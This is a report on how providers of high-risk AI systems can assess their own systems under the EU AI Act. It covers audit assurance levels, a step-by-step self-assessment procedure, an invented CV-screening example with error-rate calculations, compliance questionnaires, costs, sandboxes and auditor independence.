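AAL-1 is an audit of one system that typically takes a few weeks. Auditors can query several versions of the model with different settings and see limited non-public information. AAL-2 takes months at least and also covers the company's practices. Auditors get partial access to the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents and information about past incidents. They interview staff, test the model with its safeguards switched off, and do some continuous monitoring. AAL-3 goes further, and AAL-4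 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", a term ISAE 3000 also uses, but an AAL-1 report is not automatically an ISAE 3000 opinion.

AAL-1 could be applied to most high-risk systems with few changes. The main obstacle is cost. Three people working for four weeks at €1,000 a day would cost €60,000, eight times the €7,500 estimated earlier for a compliance assessment. A company that sells a hiring product to hundreds of customers might be able to afford that, but a small company with three customers could not.

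Parts of AAL-2, especially the interviews, the incident records and the tests without safeguards, seem justified for emergency-call software or a system used by border police. Testing the emergency-call software without dispatchers would show whether it works well only because they catch its mistakes. Other parts, such as records of how the company divides its computing power, matter for developers of advanced models but would add little here.

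AAL-4 would be disproportionate for nearly all high-risk systems, but assessors should always pursue one of its aims, which is to confirm that the system they test is the one customers use.

The levels are meant for outside auditors, but most Annex III providers will assess their own systems. A provider can copy the scope and duration of AAL-1 or AAL-2, but it should not advertise the level, because customers would think someone independent had checked the system. Any assessor should also report which versions of the system and the underlying model the assessment covers, which tools and permissions the system had, and which changes would invalidate the result.

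## How could an organisation assess its own systems?

The Act's instructions for internal control are short. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider has to check three things:

- its quality management system complies with Article 17
- the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, judging from the technical documentation
- the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, match that documentation

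Annex VI doesn't mention testing or specify who should do the checking. An engineer could approve technical documentation they wrote themselves. Article 9 does require tests, so the documentation should contain results, but a provider that wants to know whether its system works will need a more detailed procedure.

### A procedure to follow now

| Step | What to do | What can go wrong | How it shows |
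|---|---|---|---|
| List | Record every AI system the organisation makes or uses, with its version and owner | Staff work from memory | Cloud bills include systems that aren't on the list |
| Classify | Decide whether each system is high-risk, and write down why | The team describes the technology and forgets the use | Sales material promises uses that the classification doesn't mention |
| Fix the scope | State the version, users, languages and types of case | The scope covers only cases for which the team has data | Customers' logs contain other cases |
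| Fix the pass marks | Write down each metric, limit and sample size, with the date | Someone sets the limit after seeing a result | The limit is just beyond the measured value, and its record has no date |
| Collect evidence | Gather logs, data descriptions, approvals and earlier results | Staff write missing records afterwards | Records for different months have the same creation date |
| Test | Measure performance on new cases | Test cases were also in the training data | Results are much better than customers' experience |
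| Review | Have someone outside the development team repeat part of the work | The reviewer sees only what the team selected | The reviewer finds nothing new |
| Record and repair | Give each gap an owner and a deadline | The team repairs the paperwork | A new document closes the gap, without a new measurement |
| Reassess | Repeat every test that the repair could affect | The team reuses the old test cases | Scores rise but complaints don't fall |

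Collecting evidence will be hard for a company that hasn't kept records as it went. Verma and colleagues note that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. If a record is missing, the company should note that in the file. A description written from memory two years later can still help if it shows the date it was actually written.

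NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, recommends internal review by a "sufficiently empowered" decision-maker who isn't directly involved in developing or operating the system. In practice, that person should be able to delay a release.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a useful division of work, although the paper is about general-purpose models. It separates overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A small company can't have a department for each, but it can make sure whoever provides assurance doesn't also own the risk.

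### A small provider of a CV-screening tool

As an invented example, a company with 12 employees sells a CV-screening tool to 30 employers. The tool recommends each applicant for interview or sets them aside, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Because the tool is already on the market, the Act won't require an assessment until the tool's design changes significantly. But the company plans to replace the underlying model in 2028, so it decides to practise by assessing the current version.

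Staff can name three AI systems: the screening tool, a chatbot for applicants' questions and an interview scheduler. The company finds a fourth on its cloud bill. This system chooses who sees customers' job adverts. Annex III covers targeted job adverts as well as the filtering of applications, so the company has two high-risk systems, although it had planned to assess only one. It starts with the screening tool.

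The team wants to test office jobs, for which it has plenty of data. But a fifth of the applications in customers' logs are for warehouse jobs, so the scope has to include them. On 1 March, before any testing, the company writes down its main pass marks:

- for each type of job, the tool sets aside fewer than 8% of qualified applicants, with 95% confidence
- the rates for women and men differ by less than 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence
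- recruiters catch at least half of the wrong recommendations
- the company can reconstruct at least 95 of 100 past decisions

It also records where the 8% came from. Management would accept wrongly rejecting 4% of qualified applicants, and the risk register lists the assumption that recruiters correct half of the tool's mistakes (8% × 0.5 = 4%).

The test uses 600 new applications that experienced recruiters have judged qualified, half from women and half from men. The tool sets aside 31 of them, or 5.2%. Taken together, that would pass, since the upper bound is about 7%. Separating the types of job changes the result:

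- office jobs = 17 / 480 ≈ 3.5%
- warehouse jobs = 14 / 120 ≈ 11.7%

The tool sets aside 18 of the 300 women and 13 of the 300 men, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. But the 95% interval runs from about 2 points in women's favour to 5 points in men's, so the company can't tell whether the real gap is below 3 points. If these rates held, it would need about 1,500 qualified applicants of each sex to find out.

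Next, the company plants 40 wrong recommendations among real ones at two customers. Recruiters catch 11, or 27.5%. Combining this with the error rates shows how many qualified applicants would still lose an interview, if recruiters are equally alert for both types of job:

- office jobs = 3.5% × 0.725 ≈ 2.6%
- warehouse jobs = 11.7% × 0.725 ≈ 8.5%

The company should first address the problem for warehouse applicants, who are above the 4% that management accepted. Office applicants are still within that limit, despite the inattentive recruiters.

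The finance manager, who has never worked on the tool, does the internal review. She can't judge the statistics, so the company hires a statistician for that part. She does three other checks herself and finds problems in each. She picks ten model updates and asks for the approvals, compares the version number in the technical file with the one on sale, and asks to see last month's monitoring report.

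| Finding | Annex VI check | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool sets aside 3.5% of qualified office applicants | Technical documentation | Met | None |
| It sets aside 11.7% of qualified warehouse applicants | Technical documentation | Not met | Block warehouse jobs until a retrained version passes |
| The gap between women and men is 1.7 points, but could be about 5 | Technical documentation | Could not be determined | Collect more applications |
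| Recruiters catch 11 of 40 wrong recommendations | Technical documentation | Not met | Redesign the review screen, then plant new errors |
| For 22 of 100 past decisions, the log omits the customer's cut-off | Technical documentation | Not met | Log the cut-off, then draw a new sample |
| Three of ten model updates have no approval | Quality management system | Not met | Make the release software require one |
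| The file describes version 3.0, but customers have 3.2 | Design process and monitoring | Not met | Update the file at each release |
| The monthly monitoring in the file stopped in January | Design process and monitoring | Not met | Restart it and name a person responsible |

The company could summarise this as one criterion out of eight, but that would make the tool look worse for office jobs than it is, and it wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix.

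Blocking warehouse jobs is quick, but the company has to do it in the software, because a sentence in the instructions won't stop a customer who has used the tool for warehouse jobs for two years. Retraining takes longer and could change the results for office jobs, so the company would have to test the tool again on new applications for both kinds of job. If retraining cut the true error rate for warehouse jobs to 5%, the company would need about 440 qualified warehouse applicants to have an 80% chance of passing. If it tested only another 120, it would probably fail even though it had fixed the problem.

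### Three uses for the results

The same assessment can serve different purposes, and they don't all need equally strong evidence.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Defensible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Any case that makes the system fail, even an unusual one | Yes |
| Preparing for conformity assessment | A verdict on every requirement, with dated pass marks and records | Yes, as a rehearsal; later standards may change the criteria |
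| Making a claim to others | A representative sample, a stated margin of error, and enough detail for someone else to check | Only for narrow claims |

A team looking for faults in a CV-screening tool can write 20 awkward CVs in an afternoon. If the tool rejects a nurse because her CV has two columns, the team has found a real fault, even though the CVs weren't a random sample. If the tool handles all 20 correctly, the team has learned little and shouldn't advertise the result.

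In a practice assessment, the company has to cover every requirement. The pass marks it sets may prove too lax once the missing standards are published, but the logs, test cases and approval records will still be useful.

The company could defend a public claim that version 3.2 set aside 17 of 480 qualified applicants for office jobs, if it also described where the applications came from and who judged them. It could not defend "free from gender bias", because it couldn't even determine whether the gap was below its own limit. It also could not defend "compliant with the AI Act", because it has six unmet criteria. Even if it met them all, another assessor might disagree with its verdicts, since nobody has yet shown how often assessors of such systems agree.

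The declaration a provider signs after internal control is a claim of this kind. A careful provider should therefore be able to link each requirement in the declaration to a finding, and each finding to a record.

### Questionnaires that ask for answers

The EU's best-known ready-made questionnaire is ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines published in 2020. It turns the seven principles in those guidelines into questions for organisations to ask about their own systems. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the Act.

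The newer DIGIDEFENCE assessment tool (2026) is for police and other internal security organisations. Users answer most questions with "yes", "partially" or "no" and explain their answers in a text box. Some questions cover whether data sources, decisions and responsibilities are documented, but users don't have to attach a document or test result. The tool's principles include a "forensic approach" to evidence, but the form doesn't enforce it.

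The company in the example could truthfully answer that it documents the tool's decisions. It would have to open the log to discover that 22 of 100 entries were missing the cut-off.

Some of the questions are also ambiguous enough that two careful people could give opposite answers about the same system. One is whether decisions made by the AI can be "influenced or changed". The accompanying text treats a yes as a vulnerability to attackers, but a user could reasonably take the question to be about whether a recruiter can override a recommendation, which Article 14 requires. Another is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm, followed by a list of the conditions under which the Act presumes that it doesn't.

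The tool's list of high-risk areas includes only those relevant to internal security, so it leaves out employment. It refers users to the full list, but the CV company could tick "none of the above" and stop there. The tool's disclaimer does state that it neither certifies compliance nor gives a conclusive answer.

Other tools have a similar gap. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) uses tick-box answers to help users work out their role and their system's classification, but it predates the 2026 amendments. In a review of the Commission's own Compliance Checker, the law firm ZwillGen suggested adding a "starter pack" that would include the evidence an organisation should gather.

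*Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists, includes 86 cards from the PLOT4ai project. Each card has a question, usually with practical recommendations. For example, the card on data leakage warns against training a model on information from the future. The recommendations make the cards more helpful than bare questions, especially for finding faults, but the cards don't require proof that anyone followed the advice.

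Any of these questionnaires would be much more useful with three extra columns: the location of the evidence, its date, and the name of a person, other than the author, who checked it. An answer that left those columns blank would count as a gap.

### What it costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. DataGuidance reports that the Commission's supporting study estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, which implies an investment of about €176,000. The estimate covers training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

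It leaves out the quality management system, which can cost far more. The think tank CEPS (2021), which worked on the study, estimated that setting up a completely new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. Critics who quoted a total of €400,000 for a small business seem to have added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance. CEPS replied that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less.

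ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the cost of a quality management system out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of medical device makers, but it seems doubtful for a 12-person software company.

Industry figures can be higher still. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that criticises the Act, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. The Act doesn't require providers of hiring software to get a certificate, so most of that figure wouldn't apply to them.

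A few days of outside help are affordable, though the daily rate is high. BSI (2025), the British standards body and not the German agency with the same initials, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under Annex VII. The number of days depends partly on the company's size, how mature its system is and how many AI products it has. The CV company can't use Annex VII, but three days of voluntary review at that rate would cost €7,170.

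The test data could easily cost more than the reviewer. If 40% of applicants are qualified, recruiters have to judge 1,500 applications to find 600 qualified applicants. If two recruiters each spend four minutes on every application, the work takes 200 hours and costs €10,000 at €50 an hour. Several small providers could share this cost by building a common test set, as long as none of them could train on it.

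### Help for small firms, and sandboxes

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduces paperwork for small firms. Notified bodies must accept their simplified technical documentation, and a small firm's quality management system must be proportionate to its size. The firm can also comply with some parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, unless it has partner or linked companies, which excludes a start-up that belongs to a larger group. None of these changes lowers the requirements for the AI system itself, so a provider's small size doesn't justify a laxer error limit.

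Firms can also get free information from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which provides support and a searchable version of the law. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points firms to it.

A regulatory sandbox offers more direct help by letting a provider develop and test a system for a limited time before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. Article 58 of the Act requires access to be free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs. Article 57 entitles the provider to an exit report that it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

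The CV company could use a sandbox to ask whether its 8% limit is reasonable before it signs anything. But the sandboxes don't have to open until four months before the rules for hiring systems start to apply, so early applicants will have an advantage. The Commission's AI Office may open its own sandbox with priority for smaller firms. It would cover only systems the office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model, so a small company building on someone else's model would rarely qualify.

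Before selling a high-risk system, a provider can also test it in real conditions outside a sandbox, alone or with a prospective customer, if it follows the Act's rules and a testing plan. For the new version in 2028, this would be a good way to measure how many errors recruiters catch.

### Insiders and outsiders

A company's own staff are well placed to assess its systems because they can read every log, test every update on the day it is ready, and ask colleagues why a dataset looks odd. NTIA concludes that internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones, but it also reports a worry that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. That worry is a fair reason to keep working notes private, but not to withhold the final error rates from customers.

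But people tend to judge their own work leniently, as the verdict on the emotion recognition model suggests. At the CV company, the warehouse finding puts a fifth of the tool's use at risk, so someone will suggest that a few of the 14 rejected applicants weren't really qualified. That may be true, but nobody will recheck the applicants the tool accepted.

Customers also have reason to be sceptical of internal audits. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't find them credible, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results.

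Hiring an outside auditor reduces this problem but adds another, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. An auditor who charges €15,000 a year loses that income if a client leaves after failing an audit, while a fault the auditor overlooked may never be discovered. Independence doesn't guarantee competence either, as the New York audit based on random scores showed.

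The law addresses part of this criticism for notified bodies, which must be independent, impartial and competent. Accreditation is the preferred way to demonstrate competence. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, notified bodies also continue to monitor a quality management system after approving it. A voluntary reviewer of a hiring tool doesn't have to meet any of these conditions.

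Making auditors liable for false assurance would give them a reason to be strict. But one contributor to NTIA's report argued that if auditors are liable, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would favour checklists over measurements.

Changing who chooses the auditor seems more promising. The 2026 amendment does this for the few systems that the AI Office supervises and that need third-party assessment. The Commission appoints the notified body and can remove it for poor work, while the provider pays. A trade association could copy this for hiring software by assigning reviewers at random and fixing their daily rate.

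Until then, a small provider that can afford only three days of outside review should use them for the decisions where it gains most from being lenient. The reviewer should draw the test sample, settle who counts as qualified before anyone runs the tool, and keep a dated copy of the pass marks, while the provider's engineers can do the rest.
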